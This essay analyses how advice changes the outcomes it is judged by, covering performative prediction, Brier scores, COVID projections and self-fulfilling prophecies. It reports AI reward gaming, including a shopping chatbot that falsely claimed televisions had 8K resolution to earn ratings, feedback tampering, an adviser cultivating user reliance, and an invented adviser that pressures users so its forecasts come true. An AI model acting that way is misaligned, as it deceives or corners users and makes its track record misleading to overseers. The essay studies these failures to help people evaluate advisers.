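# Judging the accuracy of advice that changes outcomes: legitimate influence and outcome-steering

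## How advice changes the outcome it is judged by

People usually ask for advice because they mean to act on it, and their actions change what happens to them. An adviser who forecasts how a job, a treatment or a degree will turn out therefore influences the outcome. Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that change the outcome they predict when they are published or used. This makes accuracy an awkward measure of an adviser. A forecast may come true because the adviser foresaw the outcome, helped the person, or arranged for the forecast to come true, and readers can't tell which from a list of hits and misses.

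Economists encountered this problem first. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcomes it described. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells this history and takes up a distinction that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events and may even fulfil themselves. Advice is public in this sense even when the only person who hears it is the one whose life it concerns.

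### Umbrellas, rain dances and careers

Some forecasts leave their target alone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two people who care about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work; the other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs to know only how likely rain is. The second needs to know whether dancing causes it. Write $X_0$ for the action, $Y$ for the rain and $\pi$ for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the action on the payoff then splits in two:

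$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's direct value depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is how much rain matters multiplied by how much the action changes the rain, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, because its only possible value is in bringing rain.

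In real cases, it takes some care to choose an outcome that the decision itself doesn't affect. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted which elderly patients would die too soon after a hip or knee replacement to benefit from it. They predicted only deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, because the operation itself might have caused earlier deaths.

Whether a job suits someone depends partly on things the choice cannot affect, such as the health of the industry, but taking the job also changes the career. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) uses the example of an umbrella to explain this difference in terms of probabilities. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but in a typical causal decision each action has its own distribution of outcomes, and choosing an action means choosing among those distributions. As *Welfare as a Guiding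 Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains, there is therefore no single "true" outcome for the forecaster to find before somebody acts.

Influence alone cannot be a sign of manipulation. *Influence* here means any difference that giving the advice makes to what the user believes, does or experiences, and career advice that made no difference would be useless. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and people can meaningfully consent to being influenced, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. For a related reason, the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measure how far participants' beliefs and behaviour moved, compared with participants who saw only a static flip card, and how the model behaved in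 trying to move them.

### From message to score

An adviser's words affect the adviser's score through a chain of causes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) draws this chain as a graph in which the forecast affects an action and the action affects the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for studying predictions, decisions and outcomes together in institutions such as courts and hospitals. Personal advice needs two more links, one for what the user comes to believe and one for the rating or record, so the full chain runs from message to belief, action, outcome and score. The adviser can influence every step after the message.

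Advice can change its own rating by changing what the person believes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on satisfaction ratings given at the end of the conversation, before shoppers had found out what their purchase was like. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three models on offer had it, when none did. A customer who believes the claim is pleased and gives a good rating, which later disappointment with the television doesn't change.

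An adviser can also influence the choice itself by recommending an option because its results are easy to predict. Over many conversations, the adviser can also change how much the user relies on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, but whose messages can raise the fraction of the user's behaviour that follows that advice. If the AI is rewarded for the user's approval in each round, cultivating reliance earns it more reward once it gives enough weight to later rounds. In one worked example, the best policy for the AI never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. This result comes from a mathematical model, but it shows that a rule against direct action may do little to restrain an adviser whose advice people follow.

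An adviser may still affect the outcome after the user has acted. American school districts use early-warning systems to identify students who are unlikely to graduate and direct help to them. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that, paradoxically, if the help works, the students graduate and the original predictions look wrong. An adviser can also use its influence over outcomes to make a prediction look right.

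Finally, an adviser can improve its score while leaving the user no better off. AI researchers call one version of this *feedback tampering*, in which the system gets the user to give feedback that raises the system's reward but does nothing for the user. A milder version appeared in tests of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts users' later behaviour, including whether they will come back, and used it to select the chatbot's replies in simulated conversations. When they optimised for signals of a good relationship, such as the user agreeing, predicted return went up and signs of distress went down. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in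 signs of distress to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. (The team chose its final mix of 26 signals partly to avoid this.) They could not measure symptoms at the scale they needed because questionnaires burden users and many drop out, whereas the software logs every return automatically. Developers will often have to choose between measures like these.

### Potential outcomes, calibration and the Brier score

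To separate what the adviser foresaw from what the advice did, we need a way to describe outcomes that never happened. Statisticians use *potential outcomes*. For each possible decision $d$, write $Y(d)$ for what would happen to a given person under that decision. Someone choosing between two jobs has two potential outcomes, $Y(\text{safe})$ and $Y(\text{ambitious})$. Both are facts about that person before the choice, but we only ever see one. If a woman takes the safe job and stays, we can't tell from her record whether she would also have stayed in the ambitious one or left within months. Liu and colleagues refer to this gap by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. If a lottery sends some people to one job and some to the other, the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the average of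 $Y(\text{ambitious}) - Y(\text{safe})$.

The standard ways of scoring forecasts work well for rain. One is *calibration*, which means that events forecast with probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

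The *Brier score* asks for more. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

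The first part on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when $p = q$. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a formula that rewards forecasters for reporting their true probability when the report cannot affect the event. The second part measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest at $q = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

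A weather forecaster has no control over $q(1-q)$, but an adviser who can change $q$ can lower the expected score by making the user's life more predictable, without any gain in foresight. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules assumes this cannot happen, and that McCarthy explicitly stated the assumption in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

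### Why it matters for AI systems that learn from results

Developers have good reason to want feedback on results. Much of the training of AI assistants relies on people's judgments of single replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can weaken people's control over their own decisions, raises the worry that these judgments mostly capture momentary satisfaction. Liang and colleagues trained two shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. They trained the first on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the second on ratings given after the simulated customers had learned more about how the purchase turned out. Each of 200 real participants then used one of the chatbots. Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After participants learned whether their purchases met their requirements,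 the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

That large difference came from a setting where the chatbot could not affect the later facts, since nothing it said could change a television's resolution. The same holds for AI systems that learn to forecast public events. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a language model on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, with a reward based on the Brier score, and calibration improved by 30–40%. The questions had already resolved, so no forecast could change the answer. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, with about 2,000 new questions a day, in which the system stores each prediction and computes the reward when the event resolves. The outcome is still undecided when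 the model predicts it, but the prediction can't change the outcome as long as nobody acts on it.

Shopping recommendations are a less comfortable case. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese retailer JD.com. They took logged sessions that ended in a purchase and rewarded their agent for ranking the purchased item high in its recommendations. The new rankings cannot change purchases already in the log, but customers made those purchases while talking to a deployed agent that was showing them products, and any retrained agent that goes live will shape the purchases in the next set of logs. The reward does not measure whether the customer was glad of the item a month later.

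Suppose a developer rewards a personal adviser whenever its predictions come true. The adviser gets the same reward whether it foresaw the outcome, helped the user bring it about, or cornered the user into it. Kim and Perdomo observe that a decision rule that minimises squared error will likewise put accuracy first, regardless of how good the outcomes are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to be good at prediction. *Learning* fits the world as it is, while *steering* moves the world somewhere easier to predict. As *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes explicit, a recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks can either predict its users better or change them into more predictable ones.

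In this literature, "steering" covers both welcome and unwelcome changes, so two narrower terms are useful. *Outcome-steering* is choosing advice, or acting after giving it, so that outcomes match what the adviser said, whether or not this helps the user. *Engineered confirmation* is a match between forecast and outcome that the adviser produced for its own sake. A tutor who promises a pass and then teaches the pupil until they pass has steered the outcome, to the pupil's benefit. If the tutor predicts a fail and withholds lessons to be proved right, that is engineered confirmation.

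### Two jobs and four advisers

An invented example illustrates these possibilities. A user must choose between a safe job and an ambitious one. The adviser recommends one and then says, "You will still be there in a year."

With no further interference, 95% of users who take the safe job stay the year, as do 70% of those who take the ambitious job. On an arbitrary scale of how well the user fares, staying is worth 50 in the safe job and 100 in the ambitious one, and leaving either job is worth 20. Users with an adviser always take the recommended job, while those without one choose each job half the time.

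| Adviser | Recommends | What the adviser does afterwards | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Ambitious job | Nothing | 70% have stayed (worth 100), 30% have left (20) |
| Safe-choice | Safe job, because it is predictable | Nothing | 95% have stayed (50), 5% have left (20) |
| Coaching | Ambitious job | Helps the user do well in it | 85% have stayed and thrive (100), 15% have left (20) |
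| Retention | Ambitious job | Pressures users who want to leave | 70% have stayed willingly (100), 25% reluctantly (10), 5% have left (20) |

The candid, coaching and retention advisers all send the user to the same job with the same forecast, but they behave differently afterwards. A potential outcome in this example therefore depends on the adviser's later behaviour as well as on the job, so $Y(\text{ambitious}, \text{help})$ and $Y(\text{ambitious}, \text{pressure})$ can differ for the same person. Out of every hundred users, the coaching adviser's help keeps fifteen in the ambitious job who would otherwise have left, and these fifteen do as well as those who would have stayed anyway. The retention adviser's pressure keeps twenty-five, each of whom would have been better off leaving.

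## Conditional and unconditional accuracy

People who call an adviser accurate may mean any of four things. Take an adviser who recommends the ambitious job and gives the user a 70% chance of still being there in a year:

- The forecast may agree with what happened, so that 70% of the users who got this advice were still in their job a year later.
- The forecast for the action taken may be right, so that someone who takes the ambitious job really has a 70% chance of staying.
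- The forecasts for all the available actions may be right, including the one for the safe job that the user turned down.
- The recommended action may be the best one available.

Let $m$ stand for the advice, and let $Y=1$ if the user is still in their new job after a year. *Unconditional accuracy* is how well the adviser's forecasts agree with what in fact happened after the advice was given, so the number to get right is $P(Y=1 \mid m)$. *Conditional accuracy* is how well the adviser's forecasts of what follows each available action agree with what would follow it. Here the numbers to get right are $P(Y(a)=1)$, one for each action $a$. A simple identity connects the two:

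$$P(Y=1\mid m)=\sum_a P(a\mid m)\,P(Y(a)=1\mid a,m)$$

The chance of staying after hearing the advice is the average of the chances of staying under each action, weighted by the share of people who take that action. If everybody follows the recommendation, only the recommended action counts toward the average, so a correct forecast for that action is also a correct forecast of what will happen.

Conditional and unconditional accuracy differ when some people don't follow the advice. Suppose half of those told to take the ambitious job do so, the rest take the safe job, and the two halves are otherwise alike. After a year, 82.5% of them will still be in their job ($0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95$). The adviser's forecast of 70% was exactly right for the ambitious job, but it looks 12.5 points too low when compared with the result for the whole group. A forecast of 82.5% would match that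 result but be wrong for both jobs.

"Otherwise alike" is a large assumption. If only confident users take the ambitious job, and confident users tend to stay in any job they take, then we can learn little from them about how the others would have done there.

Correct forecasts for every action don't determine which action is best, because that also depends on what the outcomes are worth. On the scale of the worked example, the average user gets 76 from the ambitious job and 48.5 from the safe one. An adviser may know that 70% of people stay in the ambitious job and 95% in the safe one, yet wrongly recommend the safe job because fewer people leave it. Another adviser may overestimate both chances, at 90% and 99%, and still correctly recommend the ambitious job.

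Kim and Perdomo describe the ideal as a function that gives the probability of the outcome for each person under each decision. Anyone who had this function could find the best decision for any objective by comparing the probabilities under each decision. The true function may be far too complicated to learn, but they prove that a single, much simpler predictor can support nearly optimal decisions for a whole set of objectives, including conflicting ones such as accurate forecasts and good outcomes. Whoever uses the predictor still chooses the objective.

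### Why a heeded warning looks false

Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 90% chance of failing this winter if nobody repairs it and a 10% chance if somebody does. The engineer warns the owner, the owner repairs the dam, and it probably holds. If an auditor scores the 90% forecast against the result, the engineer's expected Brier score is 0.73. If the owner had ignored the warning, it would have been 0.09. The engineer's expected score is therefore about eight times worse when the owner listens. The auditor can fix this by scoring the forecast for what the owner did, which gives an expected score of 0.09 in both cases.

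Epidemic modellers met this problem in 2020. In *Report 9*, published on 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College simulated individual people catching COVID-19 at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely.

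They also projected deaths under other policies. If Britain isolated cases, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s apart from others, about 250,000 people would still die. Stricter packages added social distancing for everyone or closed schools and universities, switching these measures on and off as intensive-care cases rose and fell. The projected toll under these packages ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 over two years. A week after the report came out, the British government told people to stay at home.

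The forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed a policy that Britain did not adopt, so comparing it with the number of people who then died does not show whether the model was accurate. A perfect model would do badly in that comparison, and so would one that had overstated the danger tenfold. The model's defenders therefore cannot count the lower toll as a success either, because "the measures worked" can be said of any warning that people heed, whether or not it was accurate.

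Imperial researchers later estimated that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May without any measures, and that lockdown had saved about 3.1 million lives, 470,000 of them in the UK (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). The UK figure is at best a partial check on the March projection of 510,000 deaths. It covers only the first months rather than a whole epidemic, and it is itself the output of a model. The study, published in *Nature*, was also done by a team from the same Imperial research centre that had worked on the March projections (Wighton, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*).

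The 510,000 figure assumed that people would not change their behaviour without government orders, but Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that they would. The figure was therefore not a forecast of what would happen if the government did nothing. Such a forecast would have been lower, by an amount that depended on how frightened people became. A personal adviser who says "if you ignore me, this will happen" likewise leaves out what the user will do instead.

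### Scoring projections of "what would happen if"

*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025) advises health departments to distinguish forecasts, which predict future cases, hospitalisations and deaths, from scenario projections. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) describe forecasts as "what will happen" and scenario projections as "what would happen if", and they tried to score the projections.

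The hub asked several teams of modellers the same conditional questions. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 rounds of projections, each with four scenarios. The organisers usually created these by combining high and low values of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread. In each round, between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, and the hub pooled their projections.

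Such a projection can miss because the scenario never comes about, or because the model is wrong about what follows when it does. The organisers had tried to choose pairs of values that lay on either side of the true value. Howerton and colleagues had the data to check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 of those did contain the true value for most of the period or at its end. New variants were a bigger problem, because in seven of the 14 rounds a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

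To measure how accurate the models were when their assumptions held, Howerton and colleagues excluded the 79 of 400 weeks that came after such a variant had taken over. From the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario, or pair of scenarios, closest to the real vaccination figures and the real properties of the virus. This left 292 weeks, or 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

The pooled projections gave ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time but did so 79% of the time, compared with a median of 40% for the individual models. On a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, the pooled projections did 39% to 58% better than a simple projection that numbers would stay level. They did worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. The pooled projections were therefore informative about what would follow from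 the scenarios, but overconfident.

If the models represented the epidemic accurately, their projections should have matched events best when the assumptions were most realistic. Howerton and colleagues tested this in 42 comparisons, one for each combination of round and outcome type, and it held in only 24. In the other 18, sets of projections that included less realistic assumptions came closer to what happened. The researchers conclude that the pooled projections were sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. If we judged an adviser only by whether projections matched events, we would give full credit for these matches too.

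Realistic assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections either. Before the Delta wave of 2021, the hub's scenarios covered most later estimates of how easily the variant spread, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. They still correctly indicated that cases were likely to surge again. The assumptions were also realistic for the first Omicron wave, and those projections tracked the epidemic well.

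Howerton and colleagues had no good data on how far people complied with distancing rules, so they treated all the scenarios about those rules as equally realistic. They also point out that someone deciding whether to recommend a vaccine needs to know the difference between the scenario with it and the scenario without it. Only one of the two scenarios ever happens, and Howerton and colleagues did not try to evaluate these differences.

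### Forecasts for actions nobody took

A forecast can sometimes be checked whichever decision is made. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. Her choice doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can score the forecaster either way. Jobs fit the models that Boutilier contrasts with this example, in which people see an outcome only if they take the decision that leads to it.

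An adviser can therefore make some false forecasts without lowering its score. The safe-choice adviser could tell users that only 20% of people stay in the ambitious job, when the truth is 70%. Users would take the safe job, 95% of them would stay as forecast, and the 20% forecast would never be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of asking for forecasts under each action. Asking for them removes the problem that the decision-maker's response changes the outcome, but it lets the forecaster use a false forecast to influence that response. Economists and computer scientists have designed scoring rules that reward honest forecasts for every action, though each rule has its own requirements.

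The best available check is to assign decisions at random and record the results. Kim and Perdomo show that ordinary machine-learning methods can learn a useful predictor for all the decisions from such data. The same data can expose a false forecast. If random assignment sends one user in ten to the ambitious job against the safe-choice adviser's recommendation, about 70% of them will stay, and a few dozen cases will be enough to show that the forecast of 20% was wrong. However, random assignment tests only averages over a group, and Hudson notes that decision-makers often cannot commit to choosing a bad enough action at random. For example, no government would decide at random whether to let an epidemic run.

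Without a lottery, the remaining checks are weaker:

- We can look at people who took the other action for their own reasons, if we are willing to assume that they resemble those who didn't.
- We can build a second model. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital services*, used a separate model at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine to study the same British epidemic and possible control measures. Agreement between two models is worth less if both rest on the same early data about the virus.
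- We can run the old model again with the conditions that actually occurred, as Howerton and colleagues suggest, and see whether it reproduces what happened.
- We can check the ingredients of a forecast separately. The share of infected people who die, for instance, is open to measurement whether or not a country locks down, although crowded hospitals may change it.

We can place some trust in a model that passes all these checks, but using it for conditions that never occurred is still extrapolation. The checks provide weaker evidence the further the rejected action is from anything people have tried.

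### The four advisers' scores

The advisers in the worked example all say, "You will still be there in a year." To score them, suppose each one gives that statement its true probability $q$, given the job it recommends and what it will do afterwards. The *match rate* is the share of cases in which the outcome the adviser predicted occurred. Because $q$ is the true probability, the expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$, which for the candid adviser is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

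| Adviser | Probability given | Match rate | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Safe-choice | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Coaching | 85% | 85% | 0.1275 |
| Retention | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

By both measures, the safe-choice and retention advisers tie for first and the candid adviser comes last. All four are perfectly calibrated, and each is exactly right about the action its users take. Their scores differ only because some advisers lead their users into more predictable careers. Conditional accuracy on the action taken therefore doesn't reveal that the safe-choice adviser sends people to the worse job or that the retention adviser pressures people to stay.

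Asking for a forecast about the other job helps with the safe-choice adviser. If it answers honestly, users learn that 70% of people stay in the ambitious job and can decide for themselves whether that job is worth a 30% risk of leaving. The same question doesn't help with the retention adviser, which already recommends the better job. Even with the pressure, its average user fares better there than in the safe job (73.5 against 48.5), so it also passes the test of recommending the best action.

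The retention adviser leaves out its own later behaviour. The chance of staying in the ambitious job is 70% if the adviser does nothing, 85% if it helps and 95% if it applies pressure. A user who hears only the 95% will conclude that the ambitious job is as secure as the safe one. The adviser has not lied, but few users would see the 95% as an advantage if they were told "70% if I leave you alone, 95% if I make it hard for you to go". So a conditional forecast has to state what the adviser will do afterwards as well as what the user will do now.

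Policy forecasts need the same detail. In the projections by Ferguson and colleagues, the strictest package of measures led to 8,700 deaths if the government brought back distancing and school closures whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed 60, and to 39,000 if it waited until they passed 400. A forecast of deaths under the strictest package is of little use unless the forecaster also states how the government will act in the months that follow.

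### Advice that people follow only in part

The examples so far have assumed that users follow all the advice they are given, but real people follow only some of it. Ferguson and colleagues allowed for this by assuming, for example, that only half of households would comply with a request to quarantine together. They were forecasting what would happen if a government *made* the request, which is usually worse than what would happen if everybody obeyed it.

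For personal advice, the gap can change which option the adviser should recommend. Suppose the ambitious job in the worked example also requires six months of evening classes, and 90% of people who finish the classes stay in the job, compared with 10% of those who drop out. With staying worth 100 and leaving worth 20, finishers get 92 on average and dropouts get 28, while the safe job is still worth 48.5. "Take the ambitious job and do the classes" is excellent advice if followed. But if only one in five users finishes the classes, users who receive this advice get 40.8 on average, so the safe job would be the better recommendation. The advice is worth giving only if at least about 32% of users would finish.

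Philosophers discuss this problem through the story of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman published the first version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known one in 1986. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) retells the story. The professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. The question is whether he should accept.

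*Possibilists* say he should accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform. Accepting belongs to that series because he is able to write the review, and his laziness is no excuse. *Actualists* say he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted.

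As actualists, Jackson and Pargetter thought that the professor ought to decline. They also thought that he ought to accept and then write, since that whole course of action is better than declining. To the objection that he can't do both, they reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, that he ought to decline only because he would not write. If he did accept and write, that reason would be gone, and he would have done everything he ought. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that which options to compare depends on exactly which question one wants answered. So an adviser can answer no to "Should I accept?" and yes to "Should I accept and write?", because these are different questions.

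Possibilism looks harshest when the stakes are high, because it can require someone to take a first step that will end in disaster. It also looks odd in matters of self-interest, which most personal advice concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her not boarding has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman replies in defense of possibilism that boarding is still under her control. Others add that she may have a second, conditional obligation not to buy the ticket, given that she won't board.

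Actualists and possibilists disagree less about what an adviser should say than about what the professor ought to do. If a friend knows that the professor will not write the review whatever she tells him, actualists think she should advise him to decline. Many possibilists agree, even though they think he ought to accept. Fred Feldman explains this by arguing that an adviser, like anyone else, ought to do the best she can, which sometimes means giving false advice. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

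That is an uncomfortable licence to give any adviser people rely on. The friend could instead be honest and give both conditional forecasts, along with her estimate of which one applies: "If you write it, yours will be the best review the book could get. I don't think you will, so say no." This answer includes both the possibilist's point that he could write it and the actualist's point that he won't. It would not work on Feldman's child, but most people who ask for advice are not like that child.

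The friend is also unlikely to be certain. Most of this debate assumes that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* (2023) proposes to resolve the dispute by treating the future as open, and illustrates this with a doctor who has two injections to give a patient. It is natural for an adviser to think in probabilities in any case. To apply the 32% threshold in the evening classes example, an adviser needs to know how many users will finish, but not which ones.

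But that share is a forecast, and the advice can prevent anyone from testing it. If the friend tells the professor to decline because he would never write the review, and the professor declines, nobody finds out whether he would have written it. The safe-choice adviser could defend every recommendation by telling users they would not have lasted in the ambitious job.

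## How a forecast can be made true by changing the outcome

Even a forecast that is tested can pass for a bad reason, if someone acted on it in a way that produced the result. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named such forecasts *self-fulfilling prophecies*, by which he meant false beliefs that lead people to behave in ways that make them true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, use a broader definition that also covers some forecasts that would have come true anyway. They ask what can be wrong with a forecast that turns out to be correct.

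Their main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to "bloom". They named about 20% of the children as bloomers, but they had picked them at random. Eight months later the children took the same test again, and the named children had gained more IQ points than the rest. (Jussim and Harber, who reviewed the research on teachers' expectations in 2005, cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.)

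On this account, a self-fulfilling prophecy has four elements: somebody treats the forecast as credible, somebody uses it, the thing forecast can be changed by that use, and the predicted outcome happens as a result. The teachers believed the researchers and presumably treated the named children differently, perhaps by setting them other work or giving them more feedback. The children responded, and their scores rose.

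People may find a forecast credible without evidence for it. They may rely on it because the forecaster has a good reputation, because they like the answer, or because they need a forecast and have no other. They can use it just by forming an expectation based on it. A forecast defeats itself if its use moves the outcome away from what was predicted, as happened when the dam engineer's warning led the owner to repair the dam.

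A forecast can come true because it changes the outcome itself or because it changes how somebody measures the outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder exercises, and the pupil learns more. King and Mertens call this *substantive* sensitivity. Or the teacher may teach as before but mark the pupil's essays generously, so that only the grade changes, which they call *interpretive* sensitivity. A vague forecast such as "This pupil will succeed" is easier to confirm through generous marking than "This pupil will get at least 40 of the 50 multiple-choice questions right". Likewise, an adviser can more easily confirm "You will be happy in this job" than "You will still be there in a year", because it may be able to talk users into saying they are happy.

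King and Mertens also ask what would have happened without the forecast. A *transformative* prophecy changes the outcome, as when a pupil who would have failed succeeds. An *operative* prophecy brings about something that would have happened by another route. The harder exercises may motivate a pupil who would otherwise have found another motivation and done just as well. They contrast both with a *self-securing* prophecy, which guarantees the outcome without producing it. For example, a teacher is ready to mark a favourite pupil's essay generously but doesn't need to, because the essay is excellent by any standard.

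The retention adviser's record contains ninety-five successes for every hundred users, but doesn't distinguish between these cases. Twenty-five users stay only because of the pressure, so for them the forecast was transformative. The other seventy stay willingly but would have met the same pressure if they had tried to leave, so for them the forecast was self-securing.

### Errors that nobody notices

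When a forecast fails, people look for the mistake. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies are dangerous because they appear to succeed, which gives people no reason to look. In their invented example, a police force's data scientists send its captains daily forecasts of where crime will be high, and nobody knows that a software fault has made the forecasts essentially random.

Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record crimes that the police would otherwise have missed. After a month, the crime figures roughly match the forecasts. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols fairly and sends the same number of officers to each area as before. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress, so they record little crime there. Rotation and Avoidance see that the forecasts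 were wrong and have a reason to investigate, but Deployment doesn't, because her patrols made the forecasts look right. Doctors can face the same problem if they withdraw life support after a test predicts a poor outcome, since the patient's death then matches the prediction.

Captain Deployment will probably trust the next forecasts more. King and Mertens call this a *credibility feedback loop*. Whatever first led her to trust the forecasts will seem justified, even if it was a prejudice. If the data scientists also retrain their model on her crime figures, her patrols will influence the content of later forecasts, creating an *outcome feedback loop*. A developer who rewards an adviser for forecasts that come true builds a similar loop into its training.

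Comparing a forecast with the result gives false reassurance when the forecast helped cause that result, even though such comparisons are normally a sign of diligence. A controlled trial in which some people go without the forecast can reveal the problem, but King and Mertens point out that people often need to act before anyone can run one.

Ordinary records can sometimes take the place of a trial. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when they can. Suppose an adviser always tells confident users that they have a 90% chance of staying and hesitant users that they have a 60% chance, and the confident ones do stay longer. The records can't show whether the confidence or the forecast kept them there, because no confident user ever heard "60%". Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this problem arises in general when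 a fixed formula turns people's characteristics into forecasts, but they identify three exceptions:

- If the forecasts are partly random, similar people hear different forecasts, and analysts can compare what happens to them.
- If the forecasts come in steps, such as "low" and "high", people just either side of a cut-off are almost alike but hear different things. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off then reveals the effect of the forecast.
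- If the forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between characteristics and outcomes, its quirks give similar people different forecasts.

Each method requires a record of what every person was told, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that organisations should change how they collect data. None of the methods would expose the retention adviser, because it gives all its users the same forecast and is ready to pressure any of them.

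Most self-fulfilling prophecies are accidents. People like Captain Deployment treat something as outside their influence when their own actions affect it, which King and Mertens call a *process mistake*. Someone can also produce a self-fulfilling prophecy on purpose, but only if other people make this mistake. Rosenthal and Jacobson needed the teachers to believe in the test. Once everyone involved knows that a "forecast" is meant to bring about its own outcome, it is a plan. The coaching adviser could tell users, "I expect you to stay, because I am going to help you," and its help would work just as well.

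### Correct forecasts that people react to

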